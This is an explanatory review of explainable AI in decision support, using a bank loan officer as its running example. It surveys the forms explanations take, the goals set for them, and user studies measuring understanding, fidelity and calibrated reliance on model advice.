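# What explanations in AI decision support are for: trade-offs between understanding, calibrated trust, usability, fairness and learning

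## Explanations in decision support and the five goals set for them

A decision support system gives advice or a prediction to a person, who makes the final decision. Doctors use such systems to help identify disease, and banks use them to help decide who gets a loan. Many now run on machine learning models that even specialists struggle to follow. Designers therefore often add an explanation, meaning information shown with the output that gives reasons for it or describes how the system works. Research on building and testing these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

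An imaginary loan officer at a bank is reviewing a woman's application for a line of credit against her home. A model trained on past loans estimates a 34% risk that she will default (fail to repay). The bank's guideline is to refuse anyone above 25%, but the officer can overrule the score. The officer sees an explanation beside the score. The applicant may see one too if the bank turns her down, and so may an auditor who later checks how the model treats customers in general.

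### Four ways to explain one score

A feature attribution divides the score among the facts about the applicant used to calculate it. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Users*, write this as y = Σ aᵢtᵢ, where y is the model's output, each tᵢ is an important feature and aᵢ is that feature's contribution. The officer might see a bar chart that starts from the bank's average risk of 15%. It adds 12 points because the applicant uses 78% of her available credit, 9 for three recent credit inquiries and 4 for the young age of her accounts, then subtracts 6 for steady income, giving a risk of 34%.

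A counterfactual gives the smallest change to the application that would have changed the result. For example, if an applicant had used 45% of her credit and made one inquiry, her score might have been 24%, just under the limit. An algorithm finds a counterfactual by searching for the case closest to the applicant's own, by some measure of distance, that gets a different outcome from the model. *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) reproduces a credit-approval demonstration from IBM in this style. In the demonstration, a rejected applicant learns that three factors have to improve, starting with the number of months since her latest credit inquiry, which she can increase by waiting.

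To find a similar past case, the algorithm again looks for the nearest neighbour but no longer requires a different outcome. The officer might see an earlier customer who used 74% of her credit, had two recent inquiries, got the loan and stopped paying after fourteen months. A rule is an IF-THEN statement, such as "IF credit use is above 70% AND the applicant has made more than two inquiries in six months, THEN the risk is high."

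People without technical training can misread all four forms of explanation. For *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 members of the public around Vancouver in 2019, using paper cards that pictured each form in tasks such as estimating a house price or a diabetes risk. All the participants grasped feature attributions at once, but some took them for statements about cause and effect. One participant saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in the diabetes score and planned to change what she ate instead of going to the gym. Most models capture only correlations, so the chart did not support that plan. Similar cases confused people when those cases had different predictions. Some participants could not tell a counterfactual from an attribution, and some thought the rules were instructions that humans had fed to the AI. The interviews are good evidence that these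 misreadings happen, but the sample was too small and the card content too artificial to reliably estimate how often.

Researchers call an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it describes the behaviour of the whole model. The attribution, the counterfactual and the similar case above are all local. Rules are usually global, though a screen can highlight the clause that applied to this applicant. Sometimes the rules are themselves the model. For a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, a team from IBM built a lending model out of two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that it reached 72% accuracy, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. With a more complex model, a second method has to produce the explanation afterwards, so the explanation's fidelity,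 or how accurately it reflects what the model computed, becomes a concern.

Some researchers define "explanation" even more broadly. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey of user studies written in 2022, includes the model's confidence in a prediction, its overall accuracy and facts about its training data.

### Five goals

Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, match explanations to people's roles. A loan officer who wants to check a recommendation gets similar past applicants, a rejected customer gets the factors to change, and a bank executive gets a global summary of the model. This pairing is a sensible starting point, though it comes from a worked scenario rather than an experiment. A person's role isn't enough to determine which explanation to give, because the same officer can want several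 things from an explanation. An explanation goal is the effect an explanation is meant to have on people, and five such goals recur in research on decision support.

| Goal | Question in the loan case |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Can the officer predict what score the model will give the next applicant, and why? |
| Trust calibration | Does the officer trust the score more where it is reliable and less where it isn't? |
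| Usability | Can the officer work with the explanation without losing too much time or patience? |
| Fairness | Can the applicant or an auditor detect unfair treatment, and can the applicant contest the decision? |
| Learning | Does the officer become better at judging applications without the model? |

An auditor also needs to understand the model, but in a different way from the officer. According to Stumpf, Teso and Daly in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, the priorities in an audit are that the auditor understands the system and that the explanations accurately reflect it across as many cases as possible. Global explanations help most with this. The audit is not concerned with whether the officer follows the score on a busy afternoon.

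An explanation can succeed at one goal and fail at another. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of a bank that tells one person it refused the loan because their credit score resembled another person's. An engineer can learn something from this about which customers the model treats as alike. The applicant gets almost nothing from it, because it identifies no error she could point to and no step she could take before applying again. A counterfactual, which describes how to change the model's score, would serve her far better. But it would do little for an officer who wonders whether 34% is right, since it offers no evidence that the score is accurate.

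### Seven aims, then ten

The idea that explanations have separate purposes predates the dominance of machine learning. Early medical expert systems, which reasoned with hand-written rules, could show a doctor the rules behind a diagnosis. Buchanan and Shortliffe, who worked on such systems, soon listed debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion as other reasons to show them. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019), in *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems*, trace the later lists of purposes back to theirs.

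The most influential of those lists came from research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Tintarev and Masthoff (2007), in *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems*, named seven possible advantages of explaining a recommendation. In 2012 Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, gave each of the seven a one-line definition:

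- transparency: users can see how the system arrives at its recommendations
- scrutability: users can correct the system when it has got something wrong
- trust: users feel more confident in the system
- effectiveness: users choose things that turn out to suit them
- persuasiveness: users become keener to try or buy an item
- efficiency: users need less time to decide
- satisfaction: users find the system easier or more pleasant to work with

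They warned that the aims can conflict, and found an example in their own experiments. In four studies with films and cameras, they tailored explanations to the features each participant cared about. Participants rated an item from the explanation alone, then again after trying it or reading reviews of it. A smaller gap between the two ratings meant a more effective explanation. Tailoring unexpectedly made the explanations less effective, though it may have made people more satisfied. Jannach and colleagues describe a laboratory study of 105 participants by Gedikli and others, which found a similar conflict. Explanations built from a film's content tags were among the most effective but took significantly longer to use. Explanations that showed only how many other users had rated the film highly led people to overestimate how much they would like it.

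The findings on films may not carry over to lending, because a viewer is the final authority on whether a film was good, but a loan officer is not the final authority on whether an applicant will repay. The warning about trade-offs does apply to lending. Stumpf and colleagues still held in 2025 that designers can rarely optimise for every criterion at once and have to set priorities by context.

The seven aims only partly match the five goals. Transparency corresponds to understanding, and efficiency and satisfaction both fall under usability. Scrutability is closest to the applicant's power to contest a decision, and researchers long neglected it. Nunes and Jannach reviewed more than 200 papers on explanations and found only seven that focused on it. The two lists differ most on trust. In 2007 the aim was to increase confidence, but calibration requires less confidence wherever the model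 is weak. An explanation that makes the officer trust a bad score would therefore meet the old aim but fail the new one. Persuasiveness has the same flaw and is not among the five goals. Effectiveness is not a separate goal either, because calibrated trust is supposed to produce good decisions, though some researchers would rather measure the decisions directly.

Tintarev and Masthoff listed what a designer might want an explanation to achieve, whereas Jin and colleagues define an explanation goal as the user's own motive for looking at one. They gathered ten such motives from earlier literature: to calibrate trust, ensure safety, detect bias, resolve a disagreement with the AI, tell similar cases apart, learn from the AI, improve the outcome it predicts, communicate with others, write reports, and trade off several objectives. The list includes detecting bias and learning, which were absent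 from Tintarev and Masthoff's seven aims, but not being persuaded. The interviews suggested that the ten motives fall into two groups. People first wanted to verify the prediction, and once they trusted the system, they wanted to use it for their own benefit. One participant said that, once trust was established, they would care less about why the diabetes risk was high than about how to lower it.

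### Why success is hard to measure

Researchers have not agreed on how to tell whether an explanation has met its goals, and without that, agreeing on the goals would help little. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth presented preliminary results from a review of 160 publications, showing that researchers had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI. Many are surely synonyms or near-synonyms, which Speith identified as part of the problem. Studies also differ in whether people are meant to understand the explanation itself, the output or the model.

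Other reviews reach similar conclusions. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys from 2021 to 2025 and found that papers use the same name for different measures and different names for the same property. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), condensed the metrics in 362 publications into 41 groups but found no consensus on when to use each.

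Most of these metrics involve no people. A typical one blanks out the features that an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's confidence falls. This tests the explanation's fidelity to the model, but imperfectly, because confidence can also fall when the altered input is unlike the model's training data. It does not measure whether a loan officer understood the explanation. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review in which 97% of the papers presented their explanations as serving users, but most included no user study.

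When researchers do study people, they can measure perceived or observed understanding. Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand the system, measured by a questionnaire with statements such as "I understand the admission algorithm". Observed understanding is how accurately they can answer questions about the system or predict its output. The FICO competition measured observed understanding. Data scientists saw each entry's explanations without the model's predictions and had to work out what the model would predict. FICO weighted their accuracy at 70% and their speed at 30%, and did not score whether the explanations would improve lending decisions. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both kinds of understanding, because an officer who overestimates her grasp of the model may use it where she shouldn't. The distinction between what people report and what researchers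 observe also applies to the other goals. Tintarev and Masthoff compared ratings before and after partly because people's reports of how much an explanation helped may overlap with how much they liked it.

Trust and reliance also need separate measures. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is the behaviour of following its advice. An officer with forty files on her desk may follow a score she distrusts, and one who trusts the score may still check every case by hand. Questionnaires are meant to measure trust, although Stumpf and colleagues caution that a frequently used one tends to mix in other concepts. Reliance can be observed directly, for instance by having the officer record her own decision, see the model's recommendation and decide again. The switch rate is how often she changes her decision when the model disagrees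 with it. Bets on the system's answers are harder to classify, and the seminar report lists them as measures of both trust and reliance.

Suppose the officer switches to the AI's recommendation in six disagreements out of ten. An experimenter cannot tell from that number alone whether the officer is showing good judgement, over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) or under-reliance (rejecting right advice). The experimenter also has to know who was right each time, which is difficult in lending because a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Experimenters can use old loans with known outcomes, but those include only applicants a bank approved.

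## The case for putting understanding first

An officer who switches to the model's recommendation in six out of ten disagreements may or may not have good reasons for switching. People who put understanding first think those reasons matter, because whoever makes the final decision has to oversee the model, correct it and answer for the result. All three are hard for someone who cannot predict or explain the model's scores.

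Overseeing a model includes noticing what its score leaves out. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its score doesn't account for the seriousness of the current charge. Judges have to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. A judge who assumes that the score already reflects the charge will give the charge too little weight.

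To correct a model, people need some idea of where it went wrong. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recalls working with a team to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' typed notes and cable records dating back to the nineteenth century. Switching algorithms changed performance by 1% at most. But the power engineers could follow a simple statistical model, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data. Fixing those faults improved the predictions significantly.

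Anyone who answers for a decision must give the true reason for it. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, considers a bank that tells an applicant it refused her because her income was too low. The bank has not given her the explanation it owes her if the real reason was different or if she cannot understand the reason. An officer who doesn't know what determined the score can meet either condition only by luck.

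Some philosophers reply that a well-tested record of reliability is enough, a position Sullivan (2024) mentions in *SIDEs* among the alternatives to explanation. A good record helps with oversight because it shows how often the model is wrong, but it is much less useful to an officer who has to find the cause of an error or tell an applicant why the bank turned her down.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

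Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions, institutions should use models that people can read, instead of adding explanations to black boxes. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. The added explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, the institution could use it and discard the original. Since the institution keeps the original, the imitation must be wrong somewhere, and the person relying on the explanation can't tell where. If the imitation agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it misdescribes one case in ten.

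Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction may give the wrong reasons. A model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the American data. A second model, built to explain the first, could match its predictions fairly well by using race, even though the first model never did. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

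Rudin rejects as a myth the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate, when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, as in lending. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, over half the forms will contain an error.

In 2025 Rudin explained why simple models do so well and clarified where that claim applies. Loan outcomes are noisy, meaning that two applicants with identical files may behave differently. With noisy data, many different models perform about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. With so many good models, some are likely to be simple. For images and language, by contrast, the input largely determines the right answer, and very complex networks dominate.

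Recent comparisons mostly support this, though simpler models perform slightly worse. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compared black boxes with a model that draws one curve per feature and adds the curves up. Each was scored by how often it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The black boxes averaged 0.917 and the additive model 0.900. IBM's two-rule lending model was less accurate by a similarly small amount.

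Readable models are not always easier to explain, which is a more awkward finding for Rudin. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy settings in which interpretable models had no inherent advantage in explainability. Even a very simple model has to be tested on the people who will use it.

### The reply: useful simplifications

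Fleisher accepts that added explanations are imperfect copies but denies that this makes them worthless. His main example is LIME, a widely used method of feature attribution. To explain one refusal, LIME makes many altered versions of the application, with a different income or debt in each, and runs the black box on all of them. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting versions more heavily the closer they are to the original. The weights show which facts mattered for this applicant.

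Scientists often learn from deliberately false models. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they never interacted, yet a student who learns it understands something real about pressure and volume. The assumption makes the law simple and signals that interactions hardly matter under ordinary conditions. Fleisher argues that LIME's simplifications can work in the same way, and that understanding comes in degrees. In a well-known case, LIME revealed that an image classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. An imperfect approximation of the network was enough for the developers to see this fault.

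Sullivan agrees that some false models are useful but asks for evidence that a particular explanation is one of them. In 2021 a Dutch institute simplified a pollution model by assuming that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres. As a result, the model attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption. As one test of an explanation, Sullivan proposes removing every feature it treats as irrelevant and checking that the model's decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had run this test, and thought the leading attribution methods would probably often fail it. Loan officers also don't know when LIME is inaccurate, as physicists do with the gas law.

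*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that interpretable models are simplifications too, because they simplify the world. This is true, but a simple lending model's rules are the actual reason for the applicant's score, even if that score is wrong, whereas an added explanation may give her a reason that played no part in it. Fleisher's reply therefore works well for finding faults, where an approximate explanation can be enough, but less well for telling someone why she was refused. Rudin's argument is stronger for lending, where interpretable models lose little accuracy.

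### Measuring what a person understands

Forward simulation tests whether a person can predict the model's output for a new case. The officer studies some past applications, with the model's scores and explanations. The experimenter then shows her new applications without the scores and asks whether the model will put the risk of each above 25%. Her result is the share of cases in which her answer matches the model's. Whether the applicant repaid doesn't affect her result, so she should predict the model's mistakes as well.

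Counterfactual simulation tests whether she can predict the effect of a change. She sees an applicant, the score of 34% and the explanation, and has to say what the score would be if the applicant used 45% of the available credit instead of 78%. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) used a version in which participants chose the change themselves and had to flip the model's answer by altering one attribute.

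The main experiment had 340 participants, who predicted how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Some saw a weight for each attribute, some saw a decision tree, and some saw both. People did worse at counterfactual simulation than at forward simulation because the counterfactual task required them to reason backwards from the answer they wanted. Weights helped most with wine, where each attribute had a roughly steady effect, and trees helped most with mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular. People also found the trees harder to remember than to read. The best format therefore depends on the data and on whether people can still see the explanation when they need it.

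Someone can pass either test without understanding the model. An experienced loan officer may correctly predict a good lending model's decisions just because she knows lending. Experimenters can deal with this by including a group that gets no explanation, or by choosing a task that no participant knows anything about.

Comprehension questions are directly about the model, for example "Does a longer credit history raise or lower the score?" Stumpf and colleagues advise analysing the answers question by question, since a total can hide a question that everybody got wrong. Self-report scales use statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave" and measure only perceived understanding.

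A person can easily score high on self-report and low on prediction. The officer reads the bar chart for one applicant, finds that every bar makes sense, and agrees that she understands the model. The next applicant uses 60% of his credit and has made five inquiries. She has to guess the model's output for him, because the chart showed how much each fact contributed for the previous applicant but not how the contributions change as the facts change.

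Confident explanations can make the problem worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two language models' explanations of their own behaviour, using other language models in place of human readers. Before special training, the explanations didn't help readers predict what the explaining models would do. After training, the explanations helped weak readers but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Human readers may react differently, so it is worth testing them too, as *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) did for some of its explanations.

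### Fidelity and stability

Researchers can test an explanation's fidelity to the model without participants. They can blank out the features that the explanation ranks highest. They can also build artificial data with a known decisive feature and measure how much of that feature the explanation picks out.

Selbæk and Hammer instead try to rebuild the model from its explanations. They read off the effect of each feature, add the effects and compare the sums with the model's predictions for new cases. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than always giving the average prediction. Over 13 real datasets, SHAP, an attribution method based on game theory, scored 0.80 and LIME 0.54. When the researchers scrambled the SHAP explanations, the score fell to −0.42, as it should. Some established measures failed this kind of check, and those that give higher scores to short or sparse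 explanations even scored damaged explanations above intact ones.

Stability is how similar the explanations are for similar cases. To measure it, a tester changes an application slightly, confirms that the model's output has hardly changed, and measures how much the explanation has changed. The tester also has to decide what counts as a similar application and a similar explanation, which Stumpf and colleagues note may require human judgement.

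Stability and fidelity don't show that anyone has understood an explanation. If a bank told every applicant "We considered your credit history", its explanations would be perfectly stable. A table of 10,000 exact coefficients would have perfect fidelity, but no loan officer could use it. Selbæk and Hammer say that their score measures how informative an explanation is, and that only tests with people can measure whether it is understandable. Fidelity might still matter indirectly, if more accurate explanations led to better understanding.

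### How correct does an explanation have to be?

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree. In each trial, participants saw a jagged line that a simulated AI had labelled A or B. The label depended on one short stretch of the line, which contained a peak for A or a valley for B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size elsewhere made this stretch hard to spot. A heatmap marked the part of the line that had supposedly decided the label, but did not indicate whether to look for a peak or a valley.

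The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four levels of heatmap correctness. At 100%, the heatmap covered the decisive stretch exactly, apart from some visual noise. At 85%, 70% and 55%, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only that percentage of the highlighted area was in the right place. Participants predicted the label in 20 training trials, seeing the AI's answer after each one, and then in 20 test trials without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

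| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy in the test | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. It did not detectably drop between 70% and 55%, and the data rule out a drop as large as ten points. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated loss of 6.6 points and a plausible range from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. These results suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which the heatmap was almost useless for prediction.

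The averages combine very different results. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the test trials right, while many of the others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% right. Errors in the heatmaps thus reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, rather than making everyone slightly worse. When asked what the AI was using, 23 people across all four groups described only the coloured regions, not the line beneath them.

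Participants' self-reports barely reflected the drop in their prediction accuracy. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55% group, 37% still agreed, even though the group's predictions were close to chance. Ratings had a weak to moderate correlation with accuracy when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly no correlation when they were not. A questionnaire would therefore have been least informative about the people the explanations had not helped.

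Prediction is an imperfect measure of understanding too. Of the 23 accurate predictors in the 100% group, 9 described the wrong rule and 2 reported no pattern. Some may have understood more than they could put into words, while others may have learned a trick without knowing why it worked. The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether poor heatmaps misled people or just failed to help. The numbers apply to one artificial task and one kind of error, so a bank can't conclude from them that 85% fidelity is safe, especially since different fidelity measures would give the same explanation different scores.

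### Ranges instead of single values

Another way to improve understanding is to change what the explanation contains. A point counterfactual, the usual kind, gives a single value for each feature it changes, such as a living area of 100 square metres. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 95 to 105, which might convey more about how the model behaves. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 236 people that compared the two. The AI estimated Dutch house prices from ten features. Each participant got no explanation, feature importance scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. The counterfactuals showed which feature changes would lower the AI's estimate by €50,000.

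In the first 20 trials, participants saw the AI's estimate and any explanation, then estimated the true price. Only the interval group was significantly more accurate than the group with no explanation, and it was not significantly better than the other two explanation groups. The next 20 trials hid the AI's estimate and asked participants to predict it, a task called forward simulation, and the groups did not differ significantly.

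Röber and colleagues count the first result as better understanding of the model, but the second tests understanding more directly. A participant who sees the AI's estimate can get closer to the true price by relying on it, without knowing how the AI produced it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ranges helped people use an estimate than that they helped people understand the model. Conversely, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found in an earlier house-price experiment that people who could predict a model better did not make better use of it.

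In the last 30 trials, participants chose whether to let the AI estimate a house's price or to do it themselves. With all ten features visible, the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations. In half of the trials the researchers hid three features, and all the groups then chose the AI at similar rates, more than half the time. Perhaps people who lacked information about the house felt they had little choice, whatever explanations they had seen earlier. The interval group's greater reliance on the AI when all the features were visible is not evidence of understanding, since they were no better at predicting its estimates.

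### How much understanding is enough?

Critics can object that "understanding" has no fixed depth. A driver understands a car well enough to operate it, and a mechanic well enough to repair it. If understanding comes in degrees, almost any explanation provides some, so promising understanding commits a designer to very little.

The natural reply is that the user's task should set the depth. Stumpf and colleagues recommend a framework from research on situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The researcher Mica Endsley divided it into perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. Sanneman and Shah later applied these levels to explanations of AI:

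- Perception: the officer knows what the model did. It put the risk at 34%, above the bank's limit.
- Comprehension: she knows why. Heavy credit use and recent inquiries raised the score.
- Projection: she knows what the model would do in another case, or if this applicant paid off some of her debt.

A designer first lists the decisions a user has to make and the information each one requires, then tests whether the user has the level of understanding those decisions need. Comprehension questions can test any of the three levels (perception, comprehension and projection), while forward and counterfactual simulation test projection. A clerk who just passes scores on may need only perception. An officer who can overrule the model needs projection, because she has to recognise the kinds of case in which it will go wrong. A developer who has to repair the model also needs to know how its parts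 work.

This reply makes the goal definite, but it also makes understanding valuable for what it lets people do, and some tasks may require very little of it. An officer who only has to decide whether to follow one score might manage with a good estimate of how often similar scores are right. She would need more to explain a refusal to the applicant, or to work out why the model had begun to misjudge a whole group of customers.

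## The case for putting calibrated reliance first

Each time the loan officer sees a score, she has to decide whether to follow it. People who put calibrated reliance first judge an explanation by whether it helps her follow the score when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. They value her understanding of the model only as far as it helps her do this.

Designers often aimed simply to get people to accept advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this made sense when the advice was almost always right, as it is for simple algebra. Models now advise on harder questions and make more serious mistakes. A doctor who would have spotted a cancer unaided may miss it because the model wrongly classifies the scan as clear. Persuasion also suited advisers whose interests differed from their clients', such as a financial adviser earning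 a bonus on each sale. A bank that builds a tool for its own officers has no reason to persuade them. An officer who accepts all the tool's advice can never do better than the tool, so the bank gains nothing by involving her in the decision.

Raising people's trust in a model whether or not it is right can still improve results, which makes the mistake easy to miss. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the model was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Explanations made people more accurate, but also more likely to accept the model's wrong answers. Because the model was so much more accurate than people, almost anything that encouraged them to defer to it would have helped, though the same encouragement would have done harm with a poor model.

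### Overall accuracy and single cases

A loan officer's trust in a model is calibrated overall if it matches the model's record. If the model has been correct on 70% of past loans, she expects it to be correct about 70% of the time. Her trust is calibrated case by case if she also trusts the model more on the applications it is likely to get right and less on the others.

Overall calibration doesn't tell her which advice to follow. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate what happens when someone cannot tell right advice from wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, she is right if she follows right advice or overrides wrong advice. If the model's accuracy is p and she follows a share A of its advice, her expected accuracy is

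A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

Following a model only as often as it is right can lower a user's accuracy. Suppose the model is right on 70% of yes-or-no decisions, and she follows it on a random 70% of them and does the opposite on the rest. Her expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, compared with 70% if she always followed it.

Choosing when to rely on a model helps only if its errors have a pattern that a person can detect. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A loan officer might similarly learn that the model misjudges newly self-employed applicants.

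People notice patterns of error, but they may respond too broadly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each participant worked with two models, one trained on balanced data and one on data with far too many dengue cases. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time. When participants started with a wrong answer and the model had the right one, they switched to it an average of 55% of the time with the balanced model but only 12% with the skewed one.

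The researchers suggest that some participants noticed the skew and stopped relying on that model, even where its advice was good. That can't be the full explanation, because participants using the skewed model also became more likely over time to guess dengue themselves before they saw its advice. Still, the two models had the same visible accuracy, so no one could have predicted from a single accuracy figure how differently people would treat them.

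### Own answer, advice, final answer

To measure calibration case by case, an experimenter needs to know what the person would have done without the advice. If the officer and the model both expect an applicant to repay, her final decision doesn't show whether she relied on the model or simply agreed with it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask for an answer both before and after the advice, a procedure called a sequential design. The researchers set aside the cases in which the first answer matches the advice, which leaves four outcomes:

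| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise a person's behaviour over many cases:

- Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice
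- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both measures range from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues report them as a pair because someone can be good at accepting correct advice but bad at rejecting wrong advice.

Suppose the officer reviews 100 old loans whose outcomes the bank knows. In 40 of them, her first answer is wrong and the model's is right, and she switches to the model's answer in 30. Her relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75. In another 15, her first answer is right and the model's is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 6. Her relative self-reliance is 6/15, or 0.40. She follows most of the advice that would correct her mistakes, but she also gives up her correct answer in 9 of the 15 cases where the model is wrong.

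In the remaining 45 cases, she and the model agree, and she keeps her answers, of which 35 are right and 10 are wrong. Her total accuracy would not reveal the problem, because she is right in 50 cases on her own and 71 with the model. The table below shows her as officer A, alongside two colleagues who gave the same first answers and received the same advice.

| Officer | Switches to right advice | Keeps right answer | Final accuracy | Agreement with the model |
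|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 40 (0.75) | 6 of 15 (0.40) | 71% | 84% |
| B | 24 of 40 (0.60) | 12 of 15 (0.80) | 71% | 72% |
| C | 36 of 40 (0.90) | 12 of 15 (0.80) | 83% | 84% |

A and B are equally accurate, but B resists wrong advice twice as often. C agrees with the model as often as A does but is much better at judging when to agree. An officer who always followed the model would be right in 75 cases, more than A or B, but would have a relative self-reliance of zero.

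Schoeffer and colleagues show that we can learn little from how often a person follows a model's advice alone. If the model is right in seven cases out of ten and she follows it in seven, her final accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on how many of her three overrides reject correct advice.

The sequential design also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't begin with an unaided judgement, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it. An officer who sees the score as soon as she opens the file may defer to it more than such an experiment suggests. The ratios also leave out the ten loans that both she and the model got wrong. Those errors may be especially hard to catch. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

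Asking people how much they rely on a system is a poor substitute for measuring their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the advice, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### Mixed results from explanations

Schemmer and colleagues tested their two ratios with 200 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Half saw only the model's advice, and the other half also saw LIME highlights of the words that had influenced it. The advice was wrong for eight of the sixteen reviews. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

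The highlights seem to have made people more willing to take good advice without making them much more willing to take bad advice. The gain was barely statistically significant, though, and final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Average trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

Other explanations have moved the two ratios in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that example-based explanations produced higher relative AI reliance than feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations'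 effect on whether people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice, so the higher overall rate is not evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers disagree about what they are measuring. Ten experiments used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final answer and ignores the person's first answer. Another ten used the ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a "dominance" view, which keeps all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, to assess whether the technology's influence helped or harmed.

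These definitions can classify the same event differently. Suppose the officer wrongly expects an applicant to repay, the model also predicts repayment, and she approves the loan. This is over-reliance under the traditional view and "detrimental reliance" under the dominance view, while the ratios leave it out. Two papers that both report less over-reliance may therefore have found different things.

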